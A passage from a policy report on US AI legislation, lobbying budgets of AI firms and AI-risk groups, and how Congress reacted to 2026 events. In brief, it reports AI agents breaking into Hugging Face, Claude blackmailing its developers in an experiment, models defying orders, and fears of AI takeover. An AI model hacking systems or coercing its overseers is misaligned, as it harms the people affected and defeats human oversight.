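| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft | Not public | Still a draft in November |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Energy Department | No floor vote |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new agency | In committee in both chambers |
| Three chip bills | Mainly the Commerce Department | Cleared for the defence bill, which has yet to pass |

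### Why bills stall

The sponsors disagree about who should be in charge, as the middle column shows, and each choice favours a different set of committees. The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its sponsors had filed it as a single bill, but they split it up instead. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July. They covered subjects such as research funding and training. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

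Some Democrats want to solve this with a new panel. John Hickenlooper of Colorado has proposed a Senate select committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland a joint committee of both chambers. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, hadn't ruled out a House version. But some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea because they would lose control of the subject just as they gained the power to act on it.

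A bill's prospects in the Senate Commerce Committee can depend heavily on the chair. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace Cruz in that role. She took no part in this autumn's talks on Thune's bill, opposes a light-touch approach, and won't accept preemption by a weak federal standard. Her framework calls for enforceable standards developed by NIST, independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reports. As chair in February, she would probably require changes to a draft that Cruz could have brought to a vote in September.

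A bill that gets out of committee still needs 60 votes in the Senate, which is difficult but possible for a bill that touches AI. On 9 November senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on infrastructure permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Safety rules for frontier models are more divisive, even among Democrats, whose proposals range from technical standards to a federal charter like the ones banks need.

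Trump could also veto a bill. He has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' House total at 259 or more, so an override would need up to 31 Republican votes there. Mike Johnson, the outgoing speaker, said in September that companies could "self-police". In the same week, Kennedy said in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that passing an AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible".

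Blocking a bill is much easier than passing one because opponents need to win at only one stage. If a bill had a 70 percent chance at each of five stages (committee, the House floor, the Senate's 60 votes, agreement between the chambers and the president's signature), it would have only about a 17 percent chance of becoming law. The stages aren't independent, since a popular bill will do well at all of them, but opponents still have an advantage. AI-risk groups benefited from it when they fought the moratorium, and Nvidia benefited when it got the GAIN AI Act removed. The same advantage works against AI-risk groups now that they want a law of their own.

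Sponsors can get around some of these obstacles by attaching a measure to a bill that has to pass. Presidents are reluctant to veto the defence bill or the bills that fund the government, so the two parties make deals on them. But party leaders and the heads of the relevant committees must all agree, and a short measure with support in both parties has a much better chance than a new regulator with licensed verifiers. The chip bills suit this route well, while the FRONTIER Act, with its three tiers and emergency powers, would be a much larger addition.

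House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of finding them. The companies can ignore the request for now. When those Democrats become committee chairs in January, they will be able to subpoena documents and testimony about past incidents. This will be the Democrats' one binding power over AI companies that doesn't require 60 Senate votes or the president's signature, but it can't make a company test its next model before releasing it.

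## How this advocacy compares with ordinary lobbying

AI-risk groups lobby Congress in mostly ordinary ways. They hire former congressional aides, give draft text to friendly offices, and spend much less on registered lobbying than the companies they want regulated. They are unusual in that their donors have put far more money into research and fellowships than into lobbying, and in that some of the groups want to stop the kind of AI development that several of the field's donors have invested in.

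### What each side reports spending

The biggest technology companies have lobbied in Washington for years, and AI is only one of their subjects. Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI and Anthropic started much later, and their lobbying is still far smaller.

Most of the table's 2025 totals come from that article. Anthropic's total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and OpenAI's from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Amazon's quarterly figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and those for the last three companies come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).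 The rest of the quarterly figures come from the first Axios article.

| Company | 2025 | A recent quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $26.3 million | $5.99 million (April–June) |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | $4.4 million (January–March) |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | $3.57 million (April–June) |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | $2.69 million (April–June) |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $2.15 million (July–September) |
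| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $2.11 million (July–September) |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1.53 million (July–September) |

These seven companies spent about $78 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). By the end of September, the two had spent $9.4 million, about 50% more than in all of 2025.

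Some published totals are higher. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) says OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September, but their own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a tax-code definition of lobbying while the other two use the one in the lobbying law. That difference makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with theirs, but it doesn't explain why the published total is higher than the sum of the three reported figures.

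Double counting is a more likely explanation. A company with its own lobbyists includes the fees it pays to outside firms in its total, and those firms report the same fees as income, so adding both sets of reports counts the fees twice. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) may contain the same error, as it lists $5.3 million for Alphabet in a quarter for which Axios lists $3.57 million for Google.

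AI-risk groups report much smaller sums. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus*, which used data from the research group OpenSecrets to examine lobbying on AI and national security, found that groups concerned with AI risk and civil rights typically spent in the low six figures a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported a higher rate of spending, $230,000 for July to September 2024, equivalent to $920,000 a year. The Center for AI Policy reported $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying filings, and $74,165 for the second. The American Security Fund, which campaigns on AI safety and biosecurity, paid an outside firm $30,000 in the third quarter of 2025, according to U.S. Senate records.

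These scattered reports allow a rough estimate of the spending ratio for 2025. It assumes that ARI kept up its 2024 pace and that six other groups spent $200,000 each: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, the American Security Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI Action. With the Center for AI Policy's half-year added, the groups' total is about $2.3 million, and the seven companies would have outspent them by about 34 to 1. If the groups spent twice as much, the ratio would be 17 to 1, so the estimate is reliable only to the order of magnitude.

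A gap of this size is normal. The political scientist Lee Drutman calculated in *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015) that large corporations and their associations spent $34 on lobbying for every dollar from unions and public-interest groups combined, though the exact match between the two ratios is a coincidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic alone outspent the groups by less than 3 to 1 in 2025. If the groups had kept spending at their 2025 rate, the ratio for the first nine months of 2026 would be about 5.5 to 1, but they have probably increased their spending too. In early 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 in a quarter, less than five times as much as the Center for AI Policy. A year later, Anthropic spent $1.6 million in a quarter, and the center had closed.

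Neither ratio measures the contest over safety rules, because the companies also lobby on many other issues. Anthropic's latest filing covers children's safety online, chip exports and who pays for data centres' electricity. According to PYMNTS, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies were lobbying as much for an industrial policy that supports them as against regulation.

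AI lobbying is also hard to measure separately. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbyists' income from AI-related work in 2025 at almost $130 million. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counts 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, more than one in four federal lobbyists (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). But that count includes work on data centres and self-driving cars, and someone who raised AI once counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else.

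Anthropic, one of the three companies in POGO's lobbying total, favours some regulation, and the pro-regulation networks have spent heavily on elections. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong about lobbying, and more so about elections, when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability."

### What the filings leave out

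Lobbying reports understate the money behind AI-risk advocacy. Grant-makers gave Horizon $30.1 million over three years, or about $10 million a year, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on registered lobbying in 2025. Open Philanthropy's $112.5 million in grants to CSET and RAND exceeds what all seven companies combined spent on lobbying that year. These aren't like-for-like comparisons, because the grants covered several years and much work unrelated to catastrophic risk. But the gap between grant funding and lobbying spending explains why critics can describe a lavishly funded network while the people in it complain that they can't afford lobbyists.

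Lobbying totals also mostly leave out public campaigns. Asking voters to write to their representatives isn't a lobbying contact, so ControlAI's 200,000 messages could add little or nothing to a total. An organisation that reports under the tax code's definitions, as Nvidia does, may have to include appeals to the public and lobbying in the states. ARI's 2024 report used the narrower definition.

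The companies' reports are also incomplete, so nobody has a full total for either side. They omit most advertising, gifts to think tanks, and advice from consultants who never contact an official. They also omit election spending, which the Campaign Legal Center expects the industry to combine with lobbying, as oil and pharmaceutical companies have long done.

A filing also doesn't show which side the lobbyist took or which members of Congress they contacted. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026) names the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act but gives no position on either. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns against inferring support or opposition from such lists, or success from the amount spent. Some filings also omit the subject. Legis1 found two reports for the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in the second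 quarter of 2026, each for $110,000 and neither with an area of interest. The money may have been unrelated to AI, because Coefficient Giving also works on global health.

The six big companies that Issue One examined had 324 lobbyists between April and June, about three for every five members of Congress. The law requires lobbying reports to name each lobbyist and list their relevant past government jobs, but Congress has no equivalent public register of fellows and their funders. Some AI-risk groups, however, have published how many offices they visited and what they said there, which companies rarely do.

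Congress could close much of this gap by publishing a list of the fellows in its offices, their sponsors and the sponsors' main donors. The list would also cover fellows that AI companies help fund.

### Lobbying as free help

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) proposes that lobbyists give legislators who already agree with them information, political intelligence and labour, so that those legislators can do more of what they already wanted to do. This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with allies. People often imagine that lobbyists buy votes or change minds, but neither idea explains that pattern very well.

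The theory assumes that a member's office has limited time. Suppose an office has 40 hours a week to divide between AI and highways, and each hour produces one unit of progress. The office can choose any split that adds up to 40 units of progress. Say it chooses 20 units on each issue.

A lobbyist then offers an hour of research or drafting for every hour the office spends on AI. Each unit of progress on AI now takes the office only half an hour, so its weekly limit becomes ½*x* + *y* = 40, where *x* is units of progress on AI and *y* is hours spent on highways. The office can spend the same 20 hours on AI and make twice the progress, or it can spend 16 hours, still make 32 units of progress, and have 24 hours left for highways. Either way, it gets more done on AI without any change in the member's opinions.

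Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant, because the help comes only when the office puts in effort of its own. A member who doesn't care about AI spends no hours on it and gets nothing from the offer. An opponent might use the help to work against the lobbyist, so it makes sense for lobbyists to concentrate on their allies.

A fellow is a very large subsidy of this kind, perhaps 2,000 hours of work in a year. But the office can assign the fellow to other subjects, as Senator Gillibrand's office did with a chemical engineering student, so the subsidy isn't a matching grant. A donor who wanted to buy only AI work would do better to hire a lobbyist. Fellowships subsidize AI policy work mainly because offices that ask for an AI specialist tend to want AI work done.

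A briefing fits the theory only when the staffer is already interested. The minority of aides who kept sending Orpheus questions in 2023 were taking free help. ControlAI is less like an ordinary lobbyist because it writes to every office it can and tries to persuade people who have never thought about superintelligence, whereas Hall and Deardorff would expect a lobbyist to spend that time with allies. That may be reasonable for a cause that starts with so few allies, but it is harder work than most lobbying.

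A draft bill is the clearest example of such help because it saves the office days of work. Staffers asked Orpheus for one, and Fathom's work on independent verification gave the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act a design they could use. The Center for AI Policy also brought a bill, but the center wanted licensing more than any office did, and free drafting has little value to an office that doesn't want the result. The center reported spending roughly half a million dollars on lobbying in all, or about $1,200 for each of its 406 meetings.

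The companies can offer help that AI-risk groups can't match. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS told Chalfant that industry has distinct knowledge of what new models can do and how well the tests for them work. An office writing testing rules needs this information, and the companies that have it will be subject to those rules.

The theory also explains why extensive help has produced little law. A subsidy lets allies write better bills sooner, but it doesn't make anyone else vote for them. Blackburn's change of mind in 2025 is a partial exception, since LawAI's analysis helped change her vote while her goals stayed the same. Advocates who want Republican votes next year will need more cases like hers, or pressure from voters.

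### Contacts and expertise

Many lobbyists used to work in Congress, and researchers have tried to find out whether clients pay for their expertise or their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees. The senator's departure didn't change what the lobbyists knew about policy, so the 24 percent is a fair measure of what the connection had been worth.

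*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, found that both contacts and knowledge matter in lobbying. It treated lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaigns. When politicians moved to committees covering other subjects, connected lobbyists tended to start lobbying on those subjects too, which a specialist would have no reason to do. The paper also found a group of experts who were listened to by politicians of the opposite party. But clients paid a premium more consistently for connections than for expertise.

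Orpheus had no connections in 2023 and got meetings because he could explain AI. Since then, the groups have hired much as any lobby would. ARI's lobbyists in 2024 included Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, a former chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee. An outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, has also registered to lobby for ARI. The Center for AI Policy's three lobbyists included one with more than 16 years' experience in the House and a former technology adviser to Representative Anna Eshoo.

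A *Lobbying Report* (2026) filed in July from an address in Dover, Delaware, describes its subject as AI's opportunities and risks, including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". It lists seven lobbyists, all of whom have worked in government. Two are former congressmen, Chris Stewart and Anderson Ferguson, and others have worked for Senators Blumenthal, Fetterman and Schumer and for Nancy Pelosi, so the team has former colleagues in both parties. They lobbied on chip exports, whistleblower protection, and funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and for research on keeping AI under control. Stewart also co-founded Public First Action with ARI's Brad Carson, according to Wikipedia's *Public First Action*.

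If the research on senators applies here, such contacts will become less useful when the politicians leave office or lose their committee posts. Calidas's tie to Klobuchar was presumably useful while the senator was working on an AI bill with the majority leader, but it would help much less with her successor. Expertise on AI also goes out of date, perhaps faster, since advice written for the models of 2023 is of limited use now.

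Fellowships reverse the usual revolving door between government and lobbying. The typical lobbyist works in Congress first and sells the contacts later, while a Horizon fellow arrives with technical knowledge and makes contacts on the job. Fellows who stay in government never sell those contacts, but any who leave to lobby for an AI-risk group or an AI company will be ordinary revolving-door lobbyists. Donors will have paid for the job that trained them.

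### How often lobbying changes policy

Most lobbying doesn't change policy. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors tracked 98 issues through two Congresses at the turn of the century. They chose the issues by asking lobbyists drawn from disclosure reports what they had worked on most recently. About 60 percent of the campaigns for change failed, but when policy did change, it often changed a lot.

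The side with more money didn't usually win. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, partly because rich and poor groups often fought on the same side. This is a little encouraging for AI-risk groups, given the 34 to 1 ratio. It is also a reason to be cautious about attributing every failed bill to the tech industry's budget.

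Defenders of existing policy had the strongest advantage, and AI-risk groups were in that position when they fought the moratorium on state laws. Failing to win a federal statute on frontier models in three years would be unremarkable for any lobby, particularly one asking for a new regulator.

But the comparison is limited because the 98 issues included many small ones, such as payment rates for a single medical service, and none where public attention grew as fast as it has for AI. A 40 percent rate of policy change also doesn't mean that lobbyists caused the changes.

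Lobbying can be worth its cost even with a tiny chance of success. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) found that lobbying spending had very little effect on whether a policy passed, but estimated average returns of over 130 percent because the policies were worth so much to the companies. Green-Lowe's trillion-dollar calculation for AI safety uses the same logic, except that the benefit goes to the public and nobody can check it against a company's accounts.

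### Whether anyone profits

AI-risk groups don't sell AI, and their staff don't get a bonus when a bill passes. Many groups in Washington campaign for causes without having a product to sell. Citizen groups made up about a quarter of the main participants in the policy issues Baumgartner studied. Staff at AI-risk groups do have some stake in concern about AI risk, since their jobs and standing depend on donors who worry about it, but that is equally true of staff at a cancer charity.

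Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, objects to the donors, charging that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn of AI's dangers. The donors do have ties to the company. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic early, and Jaan Tallinn, whose fund supported the Center for AI Policy, led its first large funding round in 2021. Axios reports that Public First's bipartisan super PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. That money is separate from the company's own gifts to the network.

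Anthropic could gain from AI regulation. It advertises itself as the careful AI company, so a law requiring audits might cost it less than it would cost a rival with weaker procedures. Limits on chip sales to China would hold back Chinese competitors. Public worry about AI might also lead some customers to choose the developer they consider safest.

The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023, casting AI-risk campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted protection from competition as the bootleggers. He had his own investments to protect, and he later helped fund Leading the Future.

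Yandle's point holds even if the Baptists are sincere. A donor could hold Anthropic shares, honestly fear extinction, and support a rule that raises the value of the shares. Giving the shares to a charity would remove the personal profit, but the charity would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well. What the groups do when their cause and Anthropic's interests differ is therefore a better test than whether donors mean what they say.

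| Position AI-risk groups took | Who opposed it | Where it left Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep state AI laws, 2025 | Large technology companies and investors | On the groups' side |
| Tighter limits on chip sales to China | Nvidia | On the groups' side; likely to gain |
| California's SB 1047, as first proposed in 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta | Withheld support and asked for changes |
| A ban on superintelligence | Leading the Future's backers, among others | Would have to stop much of its research |

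The first two rows don't help us choose between the explanations, because concern about catastrophe and concern for Anthropic's profits would lead to the same position. Many critics rely on cases like these anyway, as do many defenders, who cite the groups' fights with Meta or Nvidia as evidence of independence from Anthropic.

The California bill is a more useful example. The bill, co-sponsored by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Anthropic didn't support the original version and asked for amendments, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of these changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. The groups had asked for more than Anthropic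 wanted, as one would expect of independent advocates, but the two sides weren't very far apart.

The proposed ban is the strongest evidence against a simple profit motive. ControlAI and MIRI want to prohibit what Anthropic and the other leading developers are trying to build, and an investor trying to enrich Anthropic would be unlikely to fund that. But this evidence applies only to those groups. ARI asks for standards and audits that Anthropic could accept, and it has closer financial ties to the company through Carson.

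The FRONTIER Act would require continuous outside verification only for the top tier of developers. Anthropic is almost certainly in that tier, and a start-up would be exempt. This weakens the claim that safety rules would crush small competitors, and it addresses much of Raji's worry about licensing under the current bill. The worry would still apply to a future licensing scheme without such thresholds.

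Dependence on Anthropic may become a bigger problem than profit. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network that Carson co-founded, and its employees are now among the largest sources of money for AI safety in politics. If ARI backed a rule that Anthropic strongly opposed, Carson, as ARI's president, would risk losing the network's biggest known donor, though he might do it anyway. Trahan's rewritten bill could cause such a conflict because it would add audits of recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says that Claude already leads about a quarter of its AI research and development.

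## Whether advocates or events moved Congress in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon left his job as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. AI-risk groups had wanted such a response for years. They may have caused the rise in attention, prepared members for it, or just been in Washington when it happened.

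### What members were saying before July

Some members had been talking this way for more than a year. At a mid-2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, members discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and use knowledge of any subject at least as well as a typical person. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, calling superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. Two Republicans, Neal Dunn and Nathaniel Moran, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed its developers and about AI that automates AI research. According to the article, such a hearing would have been unthinkable months earlier, though there had been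 a similar burst of interest in spring 2023.

On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes how members began with chatbots, pornographic deepfakes and military use, but soon moved on to catastrophe. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

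Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, spoke at both events, so advocates had some part in these early discussions. But members also brought up the news themselves, citing the blackmail experiment in 2025 and, in April, Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected customers because it was so good at hacking. Even before July, it was hard to separate what members had heard from advocates from what they had learned from the news.

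### From July to November

The dates in this table come mainly from *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, and from The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code |
| 23 July | House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
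| 28 July | Some 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published a 91-page investigation of the breach |
| 3 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Coxon resigned |
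| 12 September | Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development |
| 14 September | Congress returned from its recess |
| 3 November | Democrats won both chambers |

Congress did very little about the breach in August. On 4 September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that the Senate was away until the 14th and that House Republican leaders had just cut two weeks from the calendar so members could campaign. Sanders, Casar and Lori Trahan had each called for hearings, as had 20 representatives in a letter. One aide told Irwin that these requests had vanished "into the August recess void". Members also had a budget bill, the Iran war and several ethics scandals to deal with.

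Four days later Coxon resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, and he gave up his equity in the company. Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him about the danger. By the next day, according to Hindustan Times, Ro Khanna had called for a new federal agency, Anna Paulina Luna for a special session of Congress, and Chris Van Hollen for urgent talks with China. Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his Senate subcommittee was investigating the breach. Sanders invited lawmakers to a private briefing on AI risk the following week.

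In his essay, published that Saturday, Amodei argued that AI was advancing too quickly for people to keep it safe, and he worried that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months (Ruwitch 2026, *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI work, agreed with him online that a slowdown was needed. When Congress came back, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Speaker Mike Johnson warned that an emergency session would lose the race to China.

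The Democrats will have large majorities in both chambers. By 4 December they had 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Two Louisiana districts hold run-offs on 12 December, and Republicans are the favourites in both.

### Why a resignation did more than a break-in

The timing suggests that events moved Congress. Proposals that members had shown no sign of making on 4 September were widespread by the 9th. Congress's return from recess can't explain this, because the Senate was still away. Voter pressure is also a weak explanation, because a day is too short for letters and polls to build up.

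The more serious event, however, had happened in July, when agents broke into a company. If members were responding to the danger itself, they should have reacted most strongly then, or when METR and Redwood explained how serious the attack had been. Instead, they reacted most strongly to a post by Coxon, who had quit his job. The recess probably accounts for part of this. One person giving up a lot of money is also much easier to understand than a 91-page report, and Coxon appeared on television. But he cited the attack as a warning shot, and many members might have dismissed him had it not happened.

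The jump may also have been smaller than it looked. The Stanford Review counts 27 members who reposted Coxon's thread, only seven more than the 20 who had signed the letter about hearings, and reposting takes less effort than signing a letter to the speaker. Solender's "dozens" is a larger group, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, but their leaders showed little urgency and many of them were talking about plans for 2027.

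Coxon's resignation is also hard to classify as an event, because he resigned in order to warn people. It was advocacy, though by someone who had been building AI rather than lobbying about it. García Martínez of ControlAI already cited people like him in her briefings, and in September politicians heard from one directly. Counting his resignation as an event and a ControlAI briefing as advocacy is partly a way of sorting people by employer.

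### The members who were worried already

The best evidence that earlier advocacy moved Congress is the case of Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi is sympathetic to AI-risk groups, says *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, convinced Casar of the existential risk. Casar and Sanders announced their proposed ban five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted it. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

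Casar gave a different reason in public. In an interview in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he said that almost every few days there was more news of AI companies admitting that their models had escaped human control or defied orders. The two reasons are compatible. Someone who had read the book would already have an explanation for why a break-in by AI agents was alarming, and without it might have seen just another hacking case. The news then gave Casar a good moment to act. Politicians naturally cite the news in interviews, whatever first persuaded them, so we can't tell from his words which reason mattered more.

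Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, is a clearer example. His bill on AI research and threat assessment was online by mid-June, before the breach, and his office says he developed it "in consultation with" Soares. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Don Beyer of Virginia endorsed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Both men acted without a crisis to prompt them. But these are a few of Congress's 535 members, and Sherman's bill drew little notice before September.

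Soares's experience suggests that earlier advocacy had not reached most members. He told New York magazine's Intelligencer, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. Then he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six members came through the room asking how much time was left and what they should do. It seemed to him the "first time that they were asking those questions". If he is right, events prompted the members to ask, though advocacy explains why he already had a meeting scheduled and why they thought he was the person to see.

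Researchers also influenced how members interpreted the breach. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated it with METR, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Her post and another writer's got Sanders's attention, according to Irwin, and Sanders repeated his call for a pause and a ban. A Senate subcommittee later held a hearing on rogue AI. The witnesses included people whose years of work had made them obvious choices: the president of METR, the chief executive of Apollo Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes forecasts of AI disaster.

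An observer whose account thezvi reproduces was delighted by the hearing. He reported that most senators knew the details of the breach and understood why AI systems that build their own successors could become harder to control. One asked, "Should we just make RSI [recursive self-improvement] illegal?" This is one enthusiast's report of one subcommittee, whose members presumably care about AI more than most. Still, by his account they knew considerably more than the aides who asked Orpheus in 2023 what a language model was.

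A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI because having their own staff learn the subject in depth would be "a waste". Advocates who count on Democratic chairs being worried about AI next year may find one or two as dismissive as this lawmaker.

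### The claim of a coordinated campaign

The Stanford Review offers a third explanation, claiming that effective altruists used the breach, the open letter and Coxon's resignation in a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown. Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks had already shared posts asking whether Coxon was working with nonprofits that warn of AI's dangers.

Some of the evidence concerns money, and much of it is plausible and unsurprising:

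- Encode, which gave the open letter organisational support, has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.
- Redwood Research's largest donors include both of those and Coefficient Giving.
- Anthropic ranks first among contributors to Jay Obernolte's campaign committee for 2025–26 and second for Ted Lieu's.
- Steven Adler, who helps to lead Guidelight AI Standards, the other nonprofit behind the letter, donated to the Jobs and Democracy super PAC, part of the network that Anthropic funds.

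Federal law bars companies from donating directly to candidates, so the third item must refer to donations from Anthropic's employees or a political committee. That item is weak evidence about Lieu, since he was already calling for AI regulation in 2023.

The Stanford Review also counts old forum accounts, past jobs and a shared home as ties, some of them very weak. It notes that Guidelight's Page Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025, and that Longview received $17.9 million from a fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022, before Hedley's directorship. The article also calls Jaan Tallinn the leader of the Future of Life Institute, when he was only one of several founders.

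The evidence about timing is better. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Kokotajlo and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, both reposted the thread within 15 minutes. It seems more likely that someone told them it was coming than that they found it through the Journal's article.

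So Coxon almost certainly planned the publicity and may well have had help from advocates, as people who resign in protest often do. But this doesn't show that anyone planned the sequence from July to September. OpenAI would hardly have disclosed a humiliating breach to help such a plan, particularly when its president was funding a super PAC on the other side. People with the same donors and beliefs will also respond to the same news in similar ways without coordinating, as trade unions do after a factory fire. A reporter would need messages or payments linking the episodes to show that they were coordinated. The Stanford Review produces neither, and ends by questioning the network's "ultimate motives" without identifying any.

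The article prints no replies from the groups it accuses. Coxon told the Journal that leaving was his own decision. Anthropic had already said that its policy and safety work is genuine and that the risks are real. Taylor Budowich, who runs an advocacy group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Activism is a fair description of the open letter, whose organisers said publicly that two nonprofits had helped.

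Once they had Congress's attention, the groups pushed for different policies. Sanders wanted a ban, while ARI and its allies wanted standards and audits. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive company in the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, while Anthropic and the AI safety groups were sceptical.

### How much voters cared

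Voters dislike AI and want the government to act on it, but few put it near the top of their concerns. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week of September as in the previous year, thezvi reports. In the same polling, 64 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about the same as crime.

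The rise in voters' concern followed the news, so the same events seem to have moved both voters and Congress. Members had already started making proposals when the issue was still quite low on voters' lists of priorities, which suggests that many were acting on their own alarm or on a guess about where opinion was heading.

In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar cites a Data for Progress survey in which about 70 percent supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25 percent opposed it. Data for Progress is a progressive think tank, and Casar was promoting his bill. More importantly, people can tell a pollster they support a ban without having thought about what it would stop or caring whether their representative votes for it.

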